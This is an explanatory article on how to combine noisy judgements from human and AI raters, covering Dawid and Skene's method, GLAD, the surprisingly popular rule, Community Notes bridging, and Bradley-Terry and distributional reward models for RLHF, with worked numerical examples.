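| Abusive comment | 60% | 40% |
| Acceptable comment | 5% | 95% |

If the two kinds of comment are equally common, this rater is right 77.5% of the time, but a vote of "abusive" is stronger evidence than a vote of "acceptable". A vote of "abusive" is 12 times as likely for an abusive comment as for an acceptable one (60/5), while a vote of "acceptable" is only about 2.4 times as likely for an acceptable comment as for an abusive one (95/40). The developer should therefore take this rater's "abusive" votes seriously but treat the "acceptable" votes as weak evidence that a comment is acceptable.

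### Weighting votes by accuracy

Suppose a question has two answers that are equally likely before anyone votes, and the raters err independently. By Bayes' rule, a vote from a rater with accuracy p multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best way to combine the votes is to add up a weight for each rater:

weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

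| Accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 20% | −1.39 |

In the group of three, the two weaker raters have a combined weight of 0.81, which is less than the best rater's 2.20. The weighted vote therefore always follows the best rater and is right 90% of the time, while a simple majority is right 79% of the time. At least six raters with 60% accuracy would have to agree with each other to overrule the best one. A rater who is right only 20% of the time has a negative weight, so their vote counts in favour of the other answer.

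The weaker votes still affect how confident the developer should be. If both agree with the best rater, the odds that the best rater's answer is right are 9 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 20.25 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If both disagree, the odds are 9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4 to 1, or 80%.

These weights are only as reliable as the accuracy estimates behind them. A rater who gets 20 out of 20 test questions right has an estimated accuracy of 100% and an infinite weight, and could outvote everyone else on every question. A simple fix is to add one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong one, which makes the estimate 21/22, or about 95%, and the weight 3.0. *Learning From Crowds* (Raykar, Yu and colleagues, 2010) includes a correction of this kind in its method, and a developer can also use it to express prior trust in a particular expert.

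### Learning accuracy without gold labels

Gold labels are expensive, and for some questions nobody has any. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error tables without them. Their example was the patient record, where several observers may note different things and the true answer is unavailable. The algorithm has four steps:

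1. Treat the majority answer to each item as provisionally true.
2. Compare each rater's answers with these provisional labels to get an error table for each rater.
3. Use the error tables to recompute how probable each answer is for each item, much as in the weighted vote above.
4. Estimate the error tables again from these probabilities, so that an item that is 70% likely to be true counts as 0.7 of a true item and 0.3 of a false one. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

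In a simple example, three raters judge 100 claims, half of them true. Rater A is right 90% of the time, and B and C 60%, but the developer doesn't know this. To simplify the arithmetic, the example assumes that each rater is equally accurate on true and false claims, so one number can replace each error table. The first two columns show how the votes are expected to divide.

| Votes | Claims | Probability that the majority is right, after one round | Probability once the estimates settle |
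|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 34 | 98% | 95% |
| B and C outvote A | 18 | 69% | 20% |
| A and C outvote B | 24 | 82% | 90% |
| A and B outvote C | 24 | 82% | 90% |

A disagrees with the majority on 18 claims, and B and C on 24 each. Measured against the majority labels, A is therefore 82% accurate and the others 76%. When B and C outvote A, the odds that they are right are

(76/24)² / (82/18) = 10.03 / 4.56 = 2.2

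or 69%. So after one round, the algorithm still sides with B and C, but less firmly than a majority vote would. In the second round, the estimates fall to 78% for A and 70% for B and C. From the sixth round onward, the algorithm sides with A, and after hundreds more rounds the estimates settle at 90%, 60% and 60%. Dawid and Skene themselves describe the procedure as "slow but sure".

It may seem suspicious that votes alone can reveal who is right. The reason is that accurate raters agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. Two independent raters with accuracies p and q agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

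2 × agreement − 1 = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

In the example, A agrees with each of B and C on 58% of the claims, while B and C agree with each other on 52%. The left-hand side is 0.16 for each pair that includes A and 0.04 for B and C. Multiplying A's two figures and dividing by the third gives (2p − 1)² = 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64 for A, so 2p − 1 is 0.8 and p is 90%.

The square root could also be −0.8, which would make A right 10% of the time and the others 40%. *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that this ambiguity remains even when accuracy differs between the two labels. Three independent judges' votes fit exactly two sets of accuracies, each the mirror image of the other. To choose between them, a developer has to assume that raters are mostly better than chance.

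Small chance differences in how often raters agree can also change the estimates a lot. If B and C happened to agree on 54 of the 100 claims instead of 52, A's estimated accuracy would be 78% instead of 90%. Raters who are close to guessing reveal little about anyone else, so a developer with raters like B and C needs thousands of shared items, or more raters.

Even a few gold labels can anchor the estimates. They are especially important with only two judges, because a single rate of agreement isn't enough to determine two accuracies. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the algorithm to combine labels from two AI models, starting from 400 human gold labels instead of a majority vote. With plenty of votes, the algorithm can identify which categories a rater confuses without gold labels. In *BayesPath* (2026), an AI system labelled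 each tissue slide several times, and a variant of Dawid and Skene's method correctly identified the system's tendency to mistake heart for muscle.

### Difficult items and trained classifiers

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that a rater is equally accurate on every item of the same kind. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, dropped that assumption in a model called GLAD, which gives each rater a skill a and each item an easiness b:

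probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−ab))

A rater with a skill of 2 labels an item correctly 95% of the time if its easiness is 1.5, and 62% of the time if its easiness is 0.25. The algorithm estimates skill, easiness and the true labels together. A mistake on an easy item therefore lowers a rater's estimated skill more than a mistake on a hard one.

In one simulation, 50 raters labelled 1,000 images. All of them were perfect on the easy half, while on the hard half good raters were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. GLAD got 4.5% of the labels wrong, Dawid and Skene's method 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. (The paper gives the ratio of good to bad raters as 25 to 1, but a majority of such raters would almost never be wrong. The results fit a ratio of 1 to 25.)

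Whitehill and colleagues also tried GLAD on real raters. Twenty workers on Mechanical Turk judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment or were only social, a distinction that depends on a muscle around the eyes. GLAD matched the labels of two certified experts on 125 photographs, and majority voting matched them on 115. Calling every smile social would have matched them on 102. Majority voting beat that by only 13, so the raters were not very good at the task, but weighting their labels raised the margin to 23.

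GLAD can represent hard items but not misleading ones. Its formula gives any rater with positive skill at least a 50% chance of being correct, however hard the item is. If most raters, including the best ones, believe the myth that red enrages bulls, GLAD will label the claim as true and easy.

Raykar and colleagues also used the content of the items. Their algorithm trains a classifier on the current label probabilities, then uses its prediction as a starting probability for each item before counting the raters' votes. If the classifier has learned that irregular lumps on a scan are usually malignant, an irregular lump needs fewer votes before the algorithm labels it malignant.

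They measured success by how often a classifier gave a malignant lesion a higher score than a benign one. They simulated two expert radiologists and three novices labelling 2,115 regions from mammograms with biopsy results. A classifier trained by their method ranked such pairs correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 88.2% for one trained on majority labels and 91.5% for one trained on the biopsy results. This test favoured their method because the simulated radiologists erred independently, as the algorithm assumes. But the classifier also improved, from 82.8% to 87.9%, with four real radiologists who had each assessed 75 breast lesions.

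Similar methods can weight the preference comparisons used in RLHF. In *Crowd-PrefRL*, Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024) simulated groups of 7, 11 and 15 raters who compared the movements of virtual robots. Most of the raters chose wrongly between 15% and 40% of the time. The researchers weighted each rater by the pattern of agreement among them. In most cases, robots trained on the weighted votes did better than those trained on majority votes, especially when the raters differed a lot in accuracy.

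Applying this to language models requires data that developers often don't collect or release. The algorithm needs a record of which rater gave which answer, and several raters have to judge the same pair. Chhan and colleagues note that well-known public preference datasets leave out the raters' identities. They also give cost as one reason developers don't have several people label the same comparison.

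### When raters copy each other

All these methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy, which is justified only if raters' answers are independent given the true answer. Raykar and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold. For example, almost every radiologist recognises an advanced cancer, so their correct answers cluster on the same scans. Copying is a more harmful kind of dependence, because raters who copy each other agree, and so look reliable.

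Suppose three careful raters are each independently right 80% of the time. Two others are each right 60% of the time and always give the same answer, perhaps because one copies the other or both ask the same chatbot. A majority vote of all five is right 80% of the time, but a majority vote of only the three careful raters would be right 90% of the time.

| | True accuracy | Accuracy measured against majority labels | Dawid and Skene's final estimate |
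|---|---|---|---|
| Each careful rater | 80% | 77% | 56% |
| Each rater in the matching pair | 60% | 79% | 100% |

The matching pair starts with two votes out of five, so it is often in the majority and looks slightly better than the careful raters. The algorithm gives the pair more weight, which moves the estimated labels closer to the pair's answers and makes the pair look better still. By the third round, the pair outweighs all three careful raters even when those three agree. In the end, the algorithm adopts every answer the pair gives and reports its labels as certain, although only 60% of them are right.

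A developer can sometimes catch this by estimating accuracy from different groups of three raters, a check that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues explore. From the three careful raters' votes, the developer estimates that each is right 80% of the time. Grouping one careful rater with the matching pair lowers the estimate for that rater to 56%. A gap this large means that some of the raters are not independent.

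The check does not expose misconceptions that the whole pool shares. In the earlier example of clear and misleading claims, each rater is 68% accurate, but every group of three would give an estimate of 80% because the algorithm treats the popular answer as the true one. Gold labels would reveal the error.

Kohli tested whether better weighting could improve the combined accuracy of the nine AI judges, whose votes together were worth about two independent ones. On the main dataset, majority voting was right 72.0% of the time and Dawid and Skene's method 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on gold labels gave 72.2%, still far below the 94% expected of independent judges. The best result came from another dataset, where Dawid and Skene's method raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing about a tenth of the gap to independent voting. No stable method closed more than 11% of the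 gap on any of the four datasets.

Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between judges. These weights closed 21% of the gap on a set of preference comparisons but did worse than a simple majority vote elsewhere. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every stable weighting method, though identifying that judge requires gold labels. Weighting may well help more with human raters whose mistakes are less alike, as it did with the raters of smiles.

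### Answers that are more popular than expected

Weighting helps when some raters are better than others across many items. It can't help with a single question that most people get wrong, unless the developer has information besides their votes. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking each person for their answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. The developer then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

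When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people say yes because it is a large and famous city in that state, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they expect many others to get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict a large share of yes votes. The actual share is lower, which makes the correct answer, "no", surprisingly popular.

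Asking people how confident they are can't replace asking them to predict how others will answer. Prelec and colleagues show this with an idealised model, not survey data. The model compares two questions, whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, and only the second is true.

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
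| Confidence of yes voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes predicted by yes voters | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes predicted by no voters | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction of yes votes | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are identical, but the correct answers differ, so no formula that uses only votes and confidence can get both right. The predictions distinguish the two cases. The average prediction for Philadelphia is (2/3) × 86% + (1/3) × 71% = 81%, well above the actual 67%, while for Columbia it is 42%, well below the actual figure.

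Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items covering state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions judged by dermatologists, and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge, where people mostly predicted that answers would split nearly evenly, so the rule seldom overturned the majority.

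The art prices show how the rule handles a belief that everyone shares. Most artworks are cheap, so people who don't recognise a picture sensibly guess it is cheap. A majority vote counts this shared knowledge once for every voter. For a $100,000 picture, the average art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to call a picture expensive from 50% to about 25%.

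The rule has worked less well for forecasting. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, had students predict 216 American football games. The surprisingly popular answer was right 51.4% of the time and the majority 53.9%. Among the students who scored highest on a test of football knowledge, the surprisingly popular answer did better, at 60.2% against 59.0%, a difference of two or three games. In an election study, the rule also did best among people who had passed a knowledge test, but it did worse than majority voting among those who merely described themselves as extremely knowledgeable.

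This pattern makes sense, because the rule can only bring out knowledge that some raters have. The rule also depends on reasonably good predictions of how others will answer. Suppose 10% of raters believe that the Moon landings were faked, but the pool expects only 5% to say so. The conspiracy theory is surprisingly popular, so the rule selects it. Prelec and colleagues also warn that people can cheat by predicting few votes for the answer they want to win.

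An RLHF developer could apply the method by asking raters which answer is better and what share of other raters will agree. People who know why summer is warmer than winter probably also know that many others think the Earth is closer to the Sun in summer, so the method might select the correct explanation even if most raters get it wrong. It could also promote fringe beliefs, so sending surprisingly popular minority answers to an expert would be safer than accepting them automatically. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) extends the method from single questions to rankings.

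### Agreement across groups

Another way to overrule a majority is to favour items endorsed by people who usually disagree with one another, which is what bridging methods do. The best-known example is Community Notes, a feature of the social network X that began as Birdwatch. Users write short notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if raters with different viewpoints support it.

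*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out the formula that predicts how a rater will score a note, from 0 for not helpful to 1 for helpful:

predicted rating = μ + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful. The algorithm finds the other numbers by fitting the formula to all the ratings at once. It has no labels for who is liberal or conservative. *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains that the algorithm infers whatever viewpoints best account for the differences in how people vote.

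Suppose 80 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 20 have a viewpoint of −1, nobody is especially lenient or strict, and μ is 0.25.

| | Average from the 80 | Average from the 20 | Overall average | Note's viewpoint | Note's helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Note 2 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.45 |

Note 1 has the higher average because the larger camp rates it highly. The formula attributes much of that support to the note's viewpoint (0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4 = 0.9 in one camp, and 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.4 = 0.1 in the other). Only the helpfulness score counts towards publication, and it has to reach 0.40, so X would publish note 2 but not note 1.

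The algorithm also pulls every helpfulness score towards zero until enough ratings come in. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) calculates that this has the same effect as starting each note with about nine ratings of zero. Note 2 would therefore need roughly 72 ratings before its score passed 0.40. This makes the system slow and selective. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) cites earlier findings that only 11% of notes reach "helpful" status, after an average of 15.5 hours.

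Support from both camps is good evidence that a note isn't merely partisan, but it doesn't prove that the note is true. Both camps might support a note that repeats a shared misconception, such as that red enrages bulls. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), the formula also accounts for only one dimension of disagreement, so it may treat two groups that differ on something else as a single camp.

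A true note can also fail because one camp rejects it. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) observes that notes on contentious political issues rarely reach consensus, so the system can suppress sound fact-checks on them. Raters may also have a reason to vote for the outcome they expect because, according to *Auditing the Auditors* (2026), the system may mark down people who rated a note as helpful if its final score is low enough.

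*Fact-check?* (2026) compares published notes with the verdicts of Grok, X's chatbot, on 19,042 posts that users had asked it to check. Notes appeared on 7.0% of the posts that Grok judged inaccurate and on 1.6% of those it judged accurate. Notes were therefore more common on inaccurate posts, but most inaccurate posts had none. Some of the notes on accurate posts were probably justified, since 37% of them addressed matters such as missing context without disputing the main claim. Grok's verdicts can also be wrong, so both percentages are approximate.

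Bridging can help choose among texts that a language model wrote. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) cites work suggesting that the way to get notes with wide political support is to have models draft them and people score them. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) used bridging to find statements that both Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could support.

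A developer could also train a model on the helpfulness scores instead of majority preferences. Like accuracy weighting, this would require rater identities and many ratings of the same answers. The model would learn to write answers that opposing groups accept, which is a sensible aim for a summary of a political debate. But on a factual question where one group rejects the correct answer, a vague reply could score higher than an accurate one, and the model would learn to be vague.

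## How a reward model combines judgements from many raters

Majority voting, accuracy weights and bridging all need several judgements of the same item, but many preference datasets contain only one judgement per pair of answers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes one such dataset, which Anthropic collected. Each rater talked alone with an AI system and chose between two replies at every turn, so each of the more than 160,000 comparisons records one person's choice.

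When each pair gets only one vote, there is no majority to count, so the developer pools the raters' judgements later, by training a single reward model on all their choices.

### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model gives each answer a score. The usual way to connect scores with raters' choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Lambert calls the canonical basis for reward models:

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

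If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores 1 point higher, the probability is 73%, and if it scores 2 points higher, 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding 10 to every score does not change these probabilities.

In training, the developer measures how badly the model predicted each choice:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the answer the rater chose)

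If the model gave A a 73% chance of being chosen, the loss is 0.31 when the rater chose A and 1.31 when the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to minimize the average loss.

Suppose ten raters compare A and B, and seven choose A. If the model gives A a probability of p, the total loss is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when p is 0.7. The model therefore fits the votes best when it scores A higher than B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. If the developer first reduces the ten votes to one majority label, training keeps pushing p towards 1, because the data no longer include the three votes for B.

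Raters who judge different pairs of answers can still, in effect, vote on the same feature. Suppose 1,000 raters each see a different question with two answers, one of which names its source, and 700 choose that one. A model that can recognise sources will learn to score such answers about 0.85 higher than unsourced ones, even on questions that nobody has rated.

Combining many raters' judgements in a reward model can cancel individual mistakes, as a majority vote does. On about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters about 63% of the time and with the largest reward model slightly more often, even though the model had learned to predict those raters. The sample is small, and the model's earlier training on other data may explain part of the difference.

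*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports a test of whether OpenAI's reward models had learned more than the habits of particular raters. OpenAI divided the InstructGPT raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and used them to predict the choices of the fifth. The models predicted correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on.

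Those figures are better than they look, because the raters agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so no model could have predicted their choices perfectly. If every pair had split the raters in the same proportion, the split would have been about 84 to 16, and a model that always picked the more popular answer would have been right 84% of the time. If the raters had been unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the limit would have been 73%.

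A developer can have less evidence than the number of comparisons suggests. InstructGPT raters ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, and ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons. All 36 come from one person, so a rater who ranks by length makes the same mistake throughout. When OpenAI shuffled these comparisons into one dataset, its reward model overfitted, learning details of the training examples that did not carry over to new ones. OpenAI solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together and averaging their losses.

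### Random errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose that raters' clicks go wrong at random, so that a fraction f of the votes end up on the wrong answer, whatever the answers contain. The recorded preference for A is then closer to 50% than the true one:

recorded share − 1/2 = (1 − 2f) × (true share − 1/2)

| Votes flipped at random | Recorded preference for A | Score lead of A |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 |
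| 20% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.32 |

If random errors flip fewer than half the votes, A stays ahead, but the difference between the scores shrinks and becomes harder to detect. With 40% of votes flipped, A's edge over 50% falls from 40 points to 8, a fifth of its former size. Halving an edge roughly quadruples the number of votes needed to detect it, so the developer needs about 25 times as many comparisons.

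Errors that follow a cue in the answers behave differently, because the reward model can learn the cue. Recall the raters who check half the comparisons, get 80% of those right, and choose the more polished answer in the other half. They pick the correct answer 90% of the time when it is the more polished one and 40% of the time when it isn't. Suppose the reward model can recognise both correctness and polish, and awards points for each. The best fit satisfies

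correctness + polish = ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20

correctness − polish = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41

which gives 0.90 points for correctness and 1.30 for polish. A polished false answer therefore outscores a plain true one by about 0.4. More comparisons from the same raters would only make the estimate of 1.30 more precise.

Raters who flip a coin when they don't check are right 65% of the time in both situations. The model trained on their votes gives 0.62 points for correctness and none for polish. The next table compares the two reward models, assuming as before that the correct answer is more polished in four out of five pairs.

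| What raters do when they don't check | Model predicts a rater's choice | Model prefers the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a coin | 65% | 100% |
| Choose the more polished answer | 84% | 80% |

A developer who judged these reward models by how well they predict their raters would choose the wrong one. The model trained on raters who favor polish predicts its raters much better because their mistakes are predictable, but it is worse at identifying the truth. The developer could discover this only by testing the models against gold labels.

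Anthropic's project produced errors of this kind. Bai and colleagues told raters to reward only answers that were both honest and helpful, but did not expect them to check many facts. The raters often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work, though they could have discovered this by clicking on them.

The reward model also made three confident mistakes on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each case it preferred a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer with misleading content to an honest admission of ignorance. One of the misleading answers claimed that the United States has 270 presidential electors and that a candidate needs 250 of them. (There are 538, and a candidate needs 270.)

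The raters may not have caused all the errors, because the reward model had trained only on answers from AI systems, and people had written that false answer. Across the whole test, the model chose the better answer 86% of the time, against an average of 75% for people. So a reward model can be more accurate than a typical person overall and still fail badly on one kind of answer.

### Two early policies for choosing raters

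OpenAI and Anthropic dealt with unreliable raters in different ways in 2022. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants on how well they spotted harmful text and how closely they agreed with its own labels. It then trained the people it hired, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

Anthropic relied on varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" instead of heavy filtering. Its researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also be good judges of answers, so they spot-checked raters' writing rather than their choices.

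The InstructGPT raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, which had not taken the screening test and supplied no training data, reached 77.3%, so these figures don't show that screening raised agreement. Anthropic's raters agreed with its researchers 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues themselves call poor. If two people choosing at random would match half the time, 63% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26, and 72.6% to about 0.45. The projects used different prompts and compared different groups of people, so the gap doesn't show which policy produced the better reward model.

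When Anthropic's researchers reviewed their most active raters, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. Even if thousands of others had produced the rest, the effective number of raters, which accounts for their unequal contributions, would be at most about 31. That is few enough for the habits of a handful of people to affect the reward model.

Programs and AI judges have since taken over some of the raters' work, and preference training now mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to measure, according to Lambert. A widely used prompt for AI judges includes instructions to ignore the answers' length and order, which human raters might also need. On benchmarks, AI judges still tend to do worse than trained reward models.

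### When raters want different things

Suppose raters compare three answers, A, B and C, and report their preferences accurately. Sixty percent rank them A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%, so it would win any majority vote. But a reward model trained on the same comparisons scores B highest.

| Answer | Wins against the others | Average | Fitted score |
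|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% against B, 60% against C | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% against A, 100% against C | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% against A, 0% against B | 20% | −1.24 |

The reward model ranks B first. By the Bradley-Terry formula, its scores imply that 58% of raters prefer B to A, although 60% actually prefer A to B. No set of scores can match all three results, because A would need to lead B and C by the same amount, but B would also need to be far ahead of C.

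Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that, with unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate. This voting rule is known as the Borda count.

At the best fit, the model's scores rank answers by their total wins. The wins that the model predicts for an answer must add up to the wins it actually had, since otherwise a small change in its score would reduce the loss. (This ignores a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't affect the order.) An answer with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so it has more predicted wins in total, and therefore more actual wins.

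B is a reasonable compromise, because nobody ranks it last and 40% of raters rank A last. But the developer never decided to prefer compromises. If A is the only correct answer and the 40% share a misconception about it, the reward model favours a wrong answer, whereas a majority vote would have picked A.

The result also depends on which other answers are in the data. If raters had compared only A and B, A would have led by 0.41. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, puts B ahead. In practice, the AI system generates the answers being compared, so a batch of poor answers can change the order of the good ones. It is less certain how closely a real reward model follows the theorem, because it is trained on few answers to each prompt and has to generalise from their features.

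Raters can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40%, C's would rise to 50%, and A would win with 60%. Siththaranjan and colleagues note this incentive, which is well known from elections that use the Borda count.

Comparisons also don't record how much a choice matters to the rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, whose customers are mostly students from high-income families. These students prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the reward model learns to give such information low scores.

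Suppose 80% of users lose one unit of benefit from reading about the grant, and 20% gain ten. The average effect is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2, so the chatbot should mention the grant if the developer cares about average benefit. If the 20% gained only two units, the average would be −0.4. The vote would be 80% to 20% against mentioning it in both cases, so no training method that uses only those votes could distinguish the cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always identify the answer with the highest average benefit.

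They also prove that the reward model does rank answers by average benefit if the differences between raters affect every answer in the same random way. The problem arises when some answers divide raters much more than others, as the grant information does. Maximising average benefit is also risky, because it can give great weight to a few people with extreme preferences.

### Keeping information about disagreement

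Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the model learns a mean and a standard deviation for each answer, and the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

Φ((mean of A − mean of B) / √(variance of A + variance of B))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability under the bell curve. Such a model can fit the A, B and C example closely. A wide spread for A explains why it wins about 60% of the time against both a good rival and a poor one, while narrow spreads for B and C explain why B always beats C. The model can learn this without knowing which rater made which choice.

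Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's data, where raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They gave the reward models no label showing which question the raters had answered. They then checked whether each model scored a harmful answer above a safe one on a set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give harmful answers. The cautious models in the table lower an answer's score when its range is wide.

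| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Matches raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Cautious, mean and spread | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Cautious, full distribution | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement depended on the caution, because without it the two distributional models preferred the harmful answer 30.5% and 32.1% of the time, more often than the ordinary model did. The experiment tested reward models, not chatbots trained on them, so it shows only that one likely cause of jailbreaks became weaker.

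Caution can work against correct answers when raters disagree about facts. If 60% of raters choose the correct explanation of the seasons and 40% strongly prefer the popular myth, the correct explanation will have a wide range of scores. A cautious model might then score a vague answer higher because nobody objects to it. A wide range is a good reason to have an expert check an answer, but it doesn't show whether the raters differ in values or in knowledge.

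Another way to keep information is to let raters say how much better an answer is. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* turns each grade into a percentage, so that "slightly better" might count as a 60% preference and a tie as 50%. If p is the reward model's predicted probability that the answer is better, the loss for a 60% preference is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is smallest when the model scores that answer about 0.41 higher than the other. Allowing ties removes the noise added when raters must choose between answers they find equally good. In the paper's experiments, finer grades produced better reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of data, and including some ties also helped.

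The method assumes that raters' percentages average out to the true strength of preference. The paper supports this by appealing to the wisdom of crowds, but averaging would not remove a bias that raters share. If everyone calls the longer answer "slightly better" when it is slightly worse, the model will learn that error with less noise.

Developers differ on whether to use the strength of a rater's preference. Anthropic let raters indicate it, but dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest alike. For Llama 2, Meta required a larger gap between the scores of the two responses when raters saw a larger difference between them. According to Lambert, Meta removed this requirement for Llama 3 after the gains diminished.

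A developer can also train separate models for groups of raters who judge differently. Chhan and colleagues weighted simulated raters by their pattern of agreement and found early signs that the same pattern can reveal a minority with different aims. Finding such groups this way requires knowing which rater cast each vote.

*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model for robot movements that has four scoring components and learns how much weight to give each one for a given movement. In all three sets of tasks, it led to better robot behaviour on average than the single models tested, though not on every task. But the weights depend on the movement and not on the rater, so each movement still gets one score. The model can therefore apply different criteria to different movements, but it can't satisfy both raters when they disagree about the same movement.

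Training separate reward models for different groups of raters makes more sense when the groups differ in taste than when they disagree about facts. If 40% of raters believe a myth, a reward model trained only on their votes will reward the myth more reliably than a model trained on all raters' votes would.

### More items or more raters per item

A developer who wants to see where raters disagree needs several votes on the same item, and each extra vote uses money that could have paid for a vote on a new item. Studies of this trade-off appear to conflict, partly because they have different purposes.

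When collecting data to train a model, the budget is usually better spent on rating new items than on getting more ratings of the same items. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2014 paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld that reached this conclusion for training data.

Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 votes, and raters choose the better kind of answer 70% of the time, 20 points above chance. With one vote on each of 3,000 pairs, the typical error in the measured share is 0.8 points, so the edge over chance is about 24 times the error. With three votes on each of 1,000 pairs, the majority is right 78.4% of the time, but the typical error rises to 1.3 points because there are fewer results. The edge is then 28.4 points, only about 22 times the error, and the reward model is trained on a third as many prompts. Extra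 votes on each pair make more sense if new pairs are expensive, for instance because experts have to write them, or if the developer needs overlapping votes to estimate each rater's accuracy.

Developers also use ratings to rank finished AI systems. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) studied how stable such rankings are, using nearly 140,000 ratings that professional translators gave to machine translations. They simulated many small evaluations by drawing from these ratings, then measured how often a repeat evaluation kept the same order among all the systems that the first had found significantly different. On a fixed budget, rating each document's translations once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents' translations twice.

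This is what the arithmetic predicts when a system's result is the average of its ratings:

variance of the average = item variance / items + rating noise / (items × raters per item)

On a fixed budget, the total number of ratings doesn't change, so neither does the last term. Using more raters per item means rating fewer items, which makes the middle term larger. If the standard deviation is 20 both for quality between items and for ratings of the same item, then 1,000 items with one rating each give a typical error of 0.9, while 100 items with ten ratings each give 2.1.

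The translation study is a limited guide to preference comparisons. Its raters were experts, and each translation had at most three ratings. A stable ranking can also be wrong, because if every rater undervalued the same style, repeated evaluations would produce the same wrong order.

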